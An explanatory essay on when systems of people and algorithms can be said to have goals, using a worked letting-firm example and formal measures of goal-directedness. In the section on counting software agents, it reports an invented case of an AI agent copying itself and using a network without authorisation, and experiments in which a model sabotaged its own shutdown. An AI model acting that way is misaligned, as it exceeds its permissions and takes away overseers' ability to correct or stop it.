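# When a mixed system of people and algorithms can be said to have goals

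## The question and the terms it needs

A mixed system is a set of people and algorithms whose combined activity produces decisions or outcomes. Examples include a lender whose software scores applicants and whose staff approve the loans, a benefits office whose caseworkers act on an automated risk flag, and a video platform where ranking software, engineers, advertisers and uploaders together determine what people watch. People commonly talk as if such systems wanted things, saying that the lender wants market share, the platform wants attention or the office wants fewer claims. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that when people say what a country or a company wants, they usually mean it as an approximation, which can still help them predict what happens next.

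Whether a given system has goals makes a practical difference. Suppose a lender turns away most applicants from one district. If the refusals are a by-product of one badly chosen variable in the scoring software, deleting the variable ends them. If the lender's behaviour is directed at keeping those applicants out, deleting the variable will probably not work for long, because somebody will tighten the paperwork requirements or raise the minimum income and the refusals will resume.

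A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, not merely one that it causes. An *agent* is a system that has goals and acts on its information to bring them about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a rock and a firm, which both bring about an outcome, though only the firm behaves as it does because of that outcome. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

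### Five things that pass for a system's goal

People who argue about a mixed system's goals often mean different things: the purpose somebody built it for, its effects, the goals of its members, the objective written into its software, or a goal of the system as a whole.

A system's purpose is what its builders intended it to do, as set out in a founding statute, a pitch to investors or a mission statement. The system may have drifted away from that purpose years ago. *Organizational goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018), a review of management research, cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1961 point that official goals do not always reflect what actually drives an organisation's behaviour. Some systems have no builder. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes systems that emerge from the actions and interactions of their components and, over time, come to operate in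 a way that pursues goals. So a system can have a purpose without a matching goal, or a goal that nobody intended.

Effects are easier to observe than purposes. In the 1970s, the British management theorist Stafford Beer proposed judging a system's purpose by its effects alone, on the principle that "the purpose of a system is what it does." He meant this as a corrective to inferring a system's purpose from the good intentions of those who run it. Beer also conceded that the observer imputes the purpose. A car company might see its slow way of moving spare parts between garages as a system for tying up little capital in stock, while Beer, waiting for his car, saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts.

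The essayist Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The New York bus system emits four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but that is not its purpose. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure all of them. The effect alone therefore doesn't show whether it is a side effect or the part of a goal that the system managed to reach. In a sequel, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander reported the defence that readers offered most often, which was that if a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider that it may be succeeding at another purpose that matters more. He agreed that one should consider this, but objected to treating it as the only explanation, as the slogan does. This seems right, since a bad effect that goes uncorrected for years is a reason to test for a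 goal but a poor substitute for the test.

The goals of members raise a harder problem, because some scholars have held that only individual members have goals. The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces the political view of organisations to this line. On that view, a firm is a coalition whose conflicts never get resolved, and its executive is a broker who cannot simply pay everyone to agree on one overarching goal. In Gibbons's example, a business-school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to orient the school towards strategy and organisations rather than finance and accounting. An outsider would then see a school that favours strategy, although each professor may only have wanted something for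 his or her own field. Kotlar and colleagues list similar divisions inside companies, where shareholders want profit, salaried top managers want growth and product managers want quality. They treat the organisation's goals as the result of continued bargaining among such parties.

In ordinary speech, the same sentence can attribute a goal to an organization or to the people in it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List discusses the sentence "Microsoft intends to increase profits". It could be shorthand for an intention of the managers, the board or the shareholders, or it could describe an intention of the company itself. List thinks the second reading is often correct, while Cyert and March would have allowed only the first.

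The objective in the software is the most precise of the five because a programmer had to write it down, for example as minutes watched, predicted defaults or claims flagged per week. But the software is only one component, so its objective may not be the goal of the whole system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that a part's sub-goal would ideally contribute to the larger system's goal, which allows that it might not. If ranking software maximises minutes watched while moderators keep removing the videos that would earn the most minutes, the platform's combined behaviour may be directed at something that isn't written in the code.

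A goal of the whole system is an outcome that the combined behaviour of its people and algorithms is directed at. It may match the founders' purpose or the software's objective, or it may be something no one has written down. Evidence for it has to come from how the whole system behaves.

### Goals without feeling or blame

Having a goal requires little. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat goal-directedness as one of seven capacities that come in degrees, alongside representation, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva scores low on most of them. It cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A grain of sand tossed about by the current might follow the same path without having a goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, uses a similarly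 weak notion, on which agents behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, whether or not they feel anything when a goal is thwarted.

Finding out whether a state or a company pursues an outcome does not require settling whether it is conscious. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues tentatively that organised groups can have goals and beliefs without having experiences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by contrast, has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

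Moral responsibility also requires more than having a goal. On List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information those judgements need, and controls which option it takes. Many animals have goals but fail the first condition. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, likewise concludes from the earlier book by List and Philip Pettit that only some agents can be held responsible. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency, and his standard example of a legal agent is a corporation that owns property and sues in its own name. A legal person need not be a moral agent or even pursue anything, since a shell company with no staff is a legal person.

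Fourie also reports what he considers the strongest sustained objection to group agency, from the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez argues that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so a company has them at most in an "as-if" sense. If Velasquez is right, a mixed system has goals only in that sense, and moral conclusions do not follow from them without further argument. The claim that a lender will find another way to refuse the same applicants would still be true or false, and evidence could still bear on it.

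### A letting firm

The tests are easier to follow with an invented example, a firm that rents out flats. In each period, demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the firm sets a high or low rent. A high rent fits strong demand, and a low rent fits weak demand. The firm scores +1 if the rent fits and −1 if it does not.

Pricing software proposes the fitting rent 90% of the time. The manager follows the proposal two times in three. Otherwise she uses her own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. Her choice to follow or not has nothing to do with whether the proposal is correct, and the error rates are the same in strong and weak demand. The firm therefore sets the fitting rent with probability

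2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8,

and its average score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per period. Tossing a coin would average zero. Head office reviews the software's target once a quarter and can change it, so news that the market works differently may take up to three months to reach the software.

The five candidates can all differ in this case. The founders may have set the firm up to pay for their retirement. Its lettings may push up rents in the neighbouring streets. The manager may mostly want few complaints from tenants, and the software's objective is whatever target head office last approved. The firm itself may have the goal of fitting rent to demand. A success rate of 80% suggests that it does, but a firm might reach that rate through a habit that happens to suit the present market, much as the rock happens to suit the pipe.

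### Six terms

A system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. The manager's policy is to follow the software two times in three and otherwise trust her own judgement.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to prefer, like the firm's +1 and −1. The numbers are part of the description of the agent, not a further event in the world. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents that both care about how many bicycles there are, one wanting more and the other fewer. They also point out that if every outcome gets the same number, any behaviour counts as maximising utility, including the rock's. Such a description avoids false predictions only by predicting nothing informative, so a claim about a system's goal is worth testing only if some possible behaviour would count against it.

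A *causal model* is a set of variables with a statement of which ones directly affect which others, and how. In the letting firm, demand influences the software's proposal and the manager's own judgement. The proposal, her judgement and her choice of which to follow determine the rent, and the rent and demand determine the score.

An *intervention* sets a variable, or how it depends on other variables, from outside to see what else changes. If a technician locks the proposal at "high" and the manager carries on as before, the proposal fits demand only half the time, and the firm's success rate falls to 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.6, or about 53%. An owner who starts to reward low rents in strong demand instead changes how the score depends on rent and demand. For both kinds of intervention, Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that agents learn of before they choose their policies from changes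 that come afterwards, when they can no longer adapt.

An agent's *best response* is a policy that gives it the highest expected (average) utility, given what the other agents do. In symbols, policy π is a best response if E[U | π, others] ≥ E[U | π′, others] for every alternative π′, where E[U] is the agent's expected utility. If the manager cares only about the firm's score, her best response to this software is to follow it every time, which would make the firm right 90% of the time. Her actual policy does worse. Real organisations will nearly always fall short of a best response too, so a useful test has to allow for goals that a system pursues imperfectly.

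An *equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives the standard definition, the Nash equilibrium, for cases such as a worker who decides whether to attend university and a firm that decides whether to offer a job. If the software and the manager are two agents who share the firm's score as their utility function, one equilibrium has the software proposing as accurately as it can and the manager always following its proposals. In another, the software proposes at random and the manager always ignores it. Better proposals would change nothing while she ignores them, and she has no reason to follow random ones. The firm is right 90% of the time in the first equilibrium and 60% in the second, even though in both cases each agent does the best it can given the other's policy.

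### The order of the tests

The tests come in an order because each relies on the answer to the one before.

1. Mark out the system: which people, software and rules belong to it. This shows nothing yet about goals, but without it there is no definite behaviour to examine.
2. Compare how well a proposed goal predicts the system's behaviour with how well chance does. The test descends from the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Success shows that the behaviour fits the goal, though it may fit by accident.
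3. Change the consequences of the system's actions, let the news reach it, and see whether its behaviour changes to suit within a stated time. This separates the firm from the rock. The time allowed matters: a letting firm that looks inert after a month may have adapted after a quarter.
4. Decide whether a model with a single decision-maker gives the same answers about interventions as a model with several. If it does, there is a case for ascribing the goal to the whole; if not, the apparent goal may be a by-product of several agents pursuing their own.
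5. Examine whether the organisation's procedures give it beliefs and aims of its own, which would make it a group agent, an organised group that is an agent in its own right. A system can pass the earlier tests and fail this one, and it would still have a goal in the sense defined above.

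## Deciding what belongs to the system

To test the claim that the letting firm's behaviour is directed at fitting rents to demand, we first have to decide whether the firm includes head office, which actions and outcomes to record, how much detail to record them in, and how many weeks the firm gets to respond when the market changes. Together, these four choices make up a *frame*, and two careful people with different frames can reach opposite verdicts about the same firm.

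### Who and what is inside

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Had its designers known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of software trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. A policy frozen after training no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

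The letting firm's pricing software is much like the thermostat. Suppose the scoring reverses, so that low rents now score +1 in strong demand and high rents score +1 in weak demand. Proposals aimed at the old target now fit 10% of the time. The manager finds out after six weeks, stops following the software and relies on her own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. Head office finds out at the quarterly review and corrects the software's target, and she goes back to following it two times in three.

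For the software alone, the table gives the share of proposals that fit; for the other two boundaries, it gives the share of rents that fit. Where head office is outside the boundary, the figures are for the case where it doesn't change the target.

| Boundary | After one month | After two months | After four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Software and manager | 20% | 60% | 60% |
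| Software, manager and head office | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The rate is 20% because, until the manager hears the news, her own judgement is right only 40% of the time: 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.2. The software alone never adapts. The software and manager together adapt in the second month, but only the system that includes head office returns to its old success rate.

We should be somewhat suspicious of the 60%, because the manager would have reached it without any software. She and the software adapt only in the sense that a plumber and a rock do when the plumber fetches a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Almost anything combined with an agent would adapt in this sense. The recovery to 80% is better evidence about the larger system, because it requires both head office to change the target and the software to turn the target into proposals.

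### Counting software that copies and changes

The software members of a mixed system are harder to count than the human ones. *How to Count AIs* opens with an invented case in which an AI agent offers to speed up someone's home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and enlists a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By the time anyone investigates, the open-source agents no longer exist. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

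Updates make it harder to decide what belongs to the system, because developers can replace an agent's weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions and memory until nothing of the original remains. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates for the individual: the model, the hardware that runs it for a period, the model as it runs through one conversation, and a chain of such runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last. It favours the model running through one conversation, even though a service that switches models halfway would then put two individuals in the same conversation.

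*How to Count AIs* takes a more practical approach, in which the number of agents has to depend on their goals. In its example, Anna is blamed for whatever her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

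Whether copies of a model resemble the second pair of twins is an empirical question. The article cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. According to the article, this suggests that some models extend their self-interested concern to their copies. But the warning was dramatic and might have had this effect for other reasons.

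The twins' rule is circular for someone judging a mixed system, because counting the members requires knowing their goals, and testing for goals requires knowing the members. They can start with a provisional boundary and revise it if the later tests work better with another. It also helps to count roles rather than the individuals who fill them. A company can replace all its employees and remain the same company. Likewise, the letting firm can count "whatever produces the rent proposals" as one member, however many copies run and however often the vendor updates them.

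This works as long as the copies share a target and respond to the same results. But if the vendor's software also sets rents for rival firms and adjusts its proposals based on all the firms' combined earnings, the copies belong to a system larger than the firm, and a boundary around one firm leaves out part of that system.

### Which variables, and in how much detail

Leaving out a variable can change what the goal appears to be. Kenton and colleagues note that if the outcome an agent really values is missing from the causal model, their method for finding agents will label the causes of that outcome as the goal. For example, an analyst studying a lender that pursues profit might record loans and repayments but not profit. To tell whether repayment is an end or a means, she would have to cut the link between repayment and its effects, then check whether the lender's policy still responds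 to changes in repayment. She can't cut the link to profit because her model leaves profit out, so repayment looks like an end in itself. She would then expect the lender to reject applicants who default more often but pay much higher interest, when a lender that pursues profit might accept them.

Leaving out a decision has a similar result, since the method then labels the decision's effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate both results with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. A modeller who includes all three finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get correct readings. A modeller who omits the blueprint finds that somebody chose the thermometer for that purpose. If the modeller omits correctness instead, the designer's goal appears to be a certain kind of thermometer. That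 last model is a fair summary of what happened, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict what the designer would do if users switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Whether a system can be said to have goals also depends on how finely the analyst describes outcomes. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a situation by a set A of acts available to the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives an outcome a·e for each act a and state e. Two acts a and a′ count as the same if a·e = a′·e for every e in E. Merging outcomes can therefore make different acts count as the same. If the letting firm's flats always find tenants at either rent, and the analyst records only whether each flat is let, high and low rents have the same outcome in every state. They then count as one act, which leaves the firm no choice that could reveal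 a goal.

Averages can also hide a goal. Over a long period, the letting firm charges a high rent half the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), and demand is strong half the time. A firm that set its rent by tossing a coin would produce the same two averages, so an analyst who had only those averages could not tell the two firms apart.

Adding detail to a model can also change the number of agents in it. Engineers often build reinforcement-learning systems from two components, an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a system, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. They find only one agent in a coarser model, and it tries to influence the reward. They consider both models accurate. But someone who used the detailed model and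 treated only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

Garrabrant and colleagues similarly describe a corporation as one agent at one level, several departments at the next and many employees below that. The test for one agent or several includes whether the coarse and detailed descriptions agree about the effects of interventions, which is a question of causal abstraction.

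### How long to wait

Kenton and colleagues measure a system's policy after its learning has settled, which strictly would take infinitely many repetitions. Companies never reach that point, so the observer has to choose an adaptation window. A month is too short for the letting firm, but a window can also be too long. Over twenty years, manufacturers would redesign the thermostat, and the letting firm might acquire new owners, staff and software, so an observer could learn little about the original firm from its good fit to the market.

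The right time window also depends on the boundary. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, discussed "nearly decomposable" systems, in which each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post, quotes these propositions and his remark that the pattern is most obvious in formal organisations. Over a week, an observer of the letting firm could leave out head office and lose very little. Over a year, head office's targets matter a good deal, though it may not matter who argued for them at which meeting.

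### Relative or arbitrary?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from choices like these. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and that each such commitment is arbitrary.

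An observer can draw a system's boundary in different places. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Goals are too easy to attribute, since one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of 20°. The observer therefore needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. For example, rents vary under a fixed rule that sets them high when demand is strong and low when it is weak, even though the rule stays the same.

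Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They prefer to look at mechanisms, and require at least that a system's own activity changes how it transforms its inputs. But their test also depends on where the boundary is drawn, because they classify a system by the most complex processing it contains. The letting firm with its head office could therefore meet the requirement, while software with a fixed rule would not.

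Another reply is that a real agent draws its own boundary. In *Defining Agency* (2009), which Abel and colleagues build on, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde contrast agents with a "workplace" of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp. These objects form a system only because an observer finds it convenient to group them. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Fourie lists self-drawn boundaries among the conditions of enactivism, a view that grounds agency in the organisation of living things.

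The regress may be a problem for a theory of how agency arises in nature, but it is less of a problem for a regulator examining a company, because the regulator already exists. Companies also draw part of the boundary themselves when they hire and dismiss people, sign contracts and issue passwords. These actions are useful evidence of where the boundary lies, although a company may also use contractors for work it doesn't want to be held responsible for.

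Abel and colleagues are probably right that the choice of frame is arbitrary, if that means only that the system doesn't determine the frame, but their argument doesn't show that any verdict is as good as any other. A passenger walking forward through a train may move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but once somebody has fixed the frame, her speed is no longer a matter of choice. Likewise, once somebody has set the boundary at the software alone and the window at four months, it is a fact that the pricing software doesn't adapt. Abel and colleagues also claim only that plausible frames disagree about many systems, so those frames may still agree about others.

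*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which moving the boundary changes what can be proved about a learning program but not how it behaves. The program meets two situations equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, but it cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If its inability to distinguish them counts as part of the agent, the environment contains two situations and both predictions are wrong. If the inability counts as part of the environment, there is one situation, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the prediction is correct on average. A standard theorem guarantees the program a reward of 0.5 under the second description and only −0.5 under the first, although it behaves identically and receives 0.5 on average under both.

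The comparison with speed is limited because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues don't formally define a frame or say how to choose one. Garrabrant and colleagues define maps between frames, but these relate acts and outcomes, not goals. The choice of frame therefore needs a reason, which usually comes from the question somebody wants answered.

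### Choosing a boundary and spotting a bad one

To learn whether deleting a variable would end a lender's refusals, a regulator should draw the boundary around everyone who could bring them back by other means, and make the window as long as the remedy has to last. A software buyer who wants to know whether the product will cope unaided with a new market needs a much smaller boundary. In either case, some working rules help:

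1. Write down the boundary, variables, level of detail and window before looking at the results. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds such choices into its definition of an agent, and treats claims about agents as comparable only when the choices match. The same goes for comparing two lenders.
2. Imagine freezing each member's policy in turn. If the system would respond to changed consequences just as well, that member can probably go outside.
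3. Record at least one outcome beyond the suspected goal, so that a means doesn't pass for an end. Kenton and colleagues also advise using only variables that one knows how to measure and to change, and making sure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another by definition.
4. Make the window longer than the slowest review inside the boundary, plus the time that news takes to arrive, but short enough that the main members and rules stay in place. For the letting firm, four months would do.
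5. Repeat the judgement with slightly different frames.

If a small change to the boundary or time window reverses the verdict, the verdict is suspect. If the letting firm passes with a window of fourteen weeks but fails with one of twelve, the result mostly reflects the date of the quarterly review, and the observer should report that date instead of a bare yes or no. If the verdict depends on whether one part-time clerk is counted as part of the system, either the clerk does most of the adapting or there is too little data to support a verdict. A reversal after a large change can be informative. For example, adding head office can show where corrections to the target come from.

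Another sign that the boundary is too wide is that one member alone could account for all the adaptation, as with the plumber and the rock. The opposite mistake is to leave out the people who keep restoring the outcome. A lender draws the boundary too narrowly, and to its own advantage, if it blames its algorithm for loan refusals while its managers reset the algorithm's target every quarter.

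## Testing whether a goal predicts what the system does

After choosing a frame, an observer can propose a goal and test whether it helps predict what the system will do. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and researchers have since turned it into a calculation in more than one way.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the *physical stance*, she traces the electricity through the circuits, which works in principle but takes far too long. From the *design stance*, she works through the program and assumes that every part does its job, but the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for that. From the *intentional stance*, she assumes that the computer aims to win and knows the rules and the position, works out the best move, and expects the computer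 to make it. Her prediction is the same whether she calls these assumptions beliefs and desires or stored information and goal settings.

An observer has to assume something about what the system knows as well as what it wants. In another of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We expect it to go for the cheese because we suppose that it has noticed the cat and wants to eat without being eaten. If it ran towards the cat, either assumption could be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is harder to tell which is wrong with language models than with animals. It is reasonable to guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can work back from its actions to its beliefs. She can't do this as easily with a language model because she is often unsure what it wants as well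 as what it believes.

Companies are easier in this respect because they keep records. If the letting firm's files show that the manager had accurate demand figures when she set a low rent in a strong market, ignorance won't explain her decision.

### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raised an obvious objection to his own view, that it would make everything a believer. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does.

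Dennett argued that the intentional stance, which treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, doesn't help us predict what a lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we picked its beliefs and desires to match. But the stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do.

He did accept the thermostat as a believer, though of the most minimal sort. Its "belief" that the room is too cold has little to do with rooms or cold, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. If engineers gave it a way to detect people shivering, the information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would suit fewer other uses, and it would be more natural to say its beliefs were about heat. On this view, a thermostat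 differs from a person in degree. The letting firm, with its two rents and two kinds of market, is much closer to the thermostat than a real company would be.

An observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works for a given system is an objective fact. One objection is that an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, which suggests that goals might depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. They could foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

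Dennett (1991) tied this claim to data compression in *Real Patterns*. A program prints a frame of 900 dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten blank, then flips some of the dots at random. If it flips 1% of them, a sender can transmit the picture by stating the rule and listing a few exceptions, which takes far fewer than 900 bits. If it flips half, no description is shorter than the full list of dots. On this account, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, even one with exceptions.

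The letting firm's goal passes this test. Listing 1,000 rents as high or low takes 1,000 bits. Somebody who knows the demand in each period, and that the firm fits its rent to demand 80% of the time, can list them in about 722 bits.

### Some utility function fits anything

The lectern is one case of a general problem. Let o be what a system observes, a what it does, and π its policy. If the policy involves no chance, define

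U_π(o, a) = 1 if a = π(o), and 0 otherwise.

The system always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises U_π whatever it does. If the policy involves chance, the same result follows from setting U_π to 1 for every act the policy sometimes takes after observing o. Every system also maximises the constant function U(o, a) = c.

Unlike the constant function, U_π rules out some behaviour, but nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system does. If the letting firm has never faced a flood, an observer who knows only its past rents cannot specify U_π for floods until she sees what the firm charges after one.

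*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to avoid this trap. One is to penalise complicated utility functions, and the other is to require that the utility depend on something other than the system's own actions.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description states how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description states what the system is trying to achieve, and the observer works out the response from that. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of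 a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights. The thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

To decide between them, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule. They start with even odds. They then calculate how probable the observed behaviour is on average over a set of candidate goals (M_agent) and over a set of candidate input-output rules (M_device), with weights that they choose beforehand. The probability that the system is an agent is

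P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

In the general version of the method, each extra bit of length halves a description's starting weight. This deals with functions like U_π, whose descriptions are usually so long that they start with almost no weight.

One test of the method used a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the triangle wants one of the balloons and makes some proportion of mistakes. Under the device description, it reacts only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent description, by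 nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so getting there even inefficiently was good evidence that the triangle had a goal.

Two other results show how much the classification depends on the descriptions being compared. A triangle that set off towards one balloon and then turned to another looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, even though both descriptions predicted its moves badly, because the method only measures which description predicts better.

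For the letting firm, the comparison is close. Suppose that it sets 100 rents, 50 in strong demand and 50 in weak, and gets 40 right in each. As a device, it has a separate error rate for each kind of market. As an agent that wants to fit rent to demand, it has a single error rate. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, and fitting rent to demand is the only candidate goal, then

M_agent = 1 / (101 × C(100, 80)) and M_device = [1 / (51 × C(50, 40))]²,

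where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The agent description wins by about 5 to 1, and only because it uses one error rate where the device description uses two. Those odds are a rather thin basis for calling the firm an agent.

The weights also pose a problem. A device description may include a short program that works out the best way to reach a goal and carries it out, so any agent can be described as a device by adding a fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions for computing time, but the time agents spend planning is then not counted, so the researchers have to add a handicap for agents to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

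### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. It does not compare the goal with a rival description of the system.

The observer first needs to know what pursuing the utility function would look like, and she can't assume that the system is perfect at it. So for every average utility that the system could achieve, she takes the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect (in technical terms, the one with the highest entropy). This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision, these *maximum entropy policies* all have the form

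π_β(a | o) = exp(β × E[U | a, o]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, o]),

where the sum runs over all available acts a′. The number β expresses how strongly the system favours acts with high utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best act. A negative β favours bad acts.

She then picks the β that predicts the system's actual behaviour best, and compares that prediction with a random guess among the n available acts:

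MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | o) − ln(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system really does. With several decisions, she adds up the terms.

Treat the letting firm as a box into which demand goes and out of which a rent comes. Since its utilities are +1 and −1, the best β is ln 2, at which π_β fits the rent 80% of the time, as the firm does. The firm's score is therefore

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.193.

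A firm that always fitted its rents would score 0.693, and one that tossed a coin would score zero.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several things about the measure that matter when somebody applies it to an organisation.

MEG is never negative, and for one decision among n options it is at most ln n. The letting firm can't score above ln 2 = 0.693, but a firm with three possible rents could reach ln 3 = 1.099, so it makes sense to divide each score by its maximum before comparing systems. The letting firm reaches 28% of its maximum, the same as the share of bits that its goal saved in the compression example.

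Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change MEG. MEG should have this property, because the firm doesn't become more goal-directed when its accountants switch from pounds to pence.

**Causal influence.** A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. The letting firm's high rents usually coincide with strong demand, but if its rents have no effect on demand, the firm scores zero for the goal of making demand strong.

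The multiplier in the rule about scale can be negative, so a benefits office that turns down the neediest applicant nine times in ten scores as high for the goal of helping the neediest as an office that picks that applicant nine times in ten. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident, and neither office's record looks accidental. They also suggest fixing it by putting a minus sign in front of the score when the system does worse than chance.

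It would be wise to use the minus sign for mixed systems. When the letting firm's scoring reverses and the software keeps proposing the old rents, its proposals fit the new target only 10% of the time. Without the sign, the software scores 0.368 for the new target, the same as for the old one, even though it hasn't responded to the change.

The lectern can also score as goal-directed if the modeller lists an option it doesn't have. If staying put is its only option, then n = 1 and its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. But if the modeller gives it the options "stay" and "leave", it always stays and gets the full ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for the goal of remaining where it is. So before scoring an organisation, the modeller should check that it could have done the other things on the list. For example, if the law forbids a charity to make a profit, the fact that it makes none is not evidence about its goals.

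Easy goals also produce low scores. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, even a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have done well. For the same reason, a lender that stays solvent through a boom gives little evidence that it is trying to.

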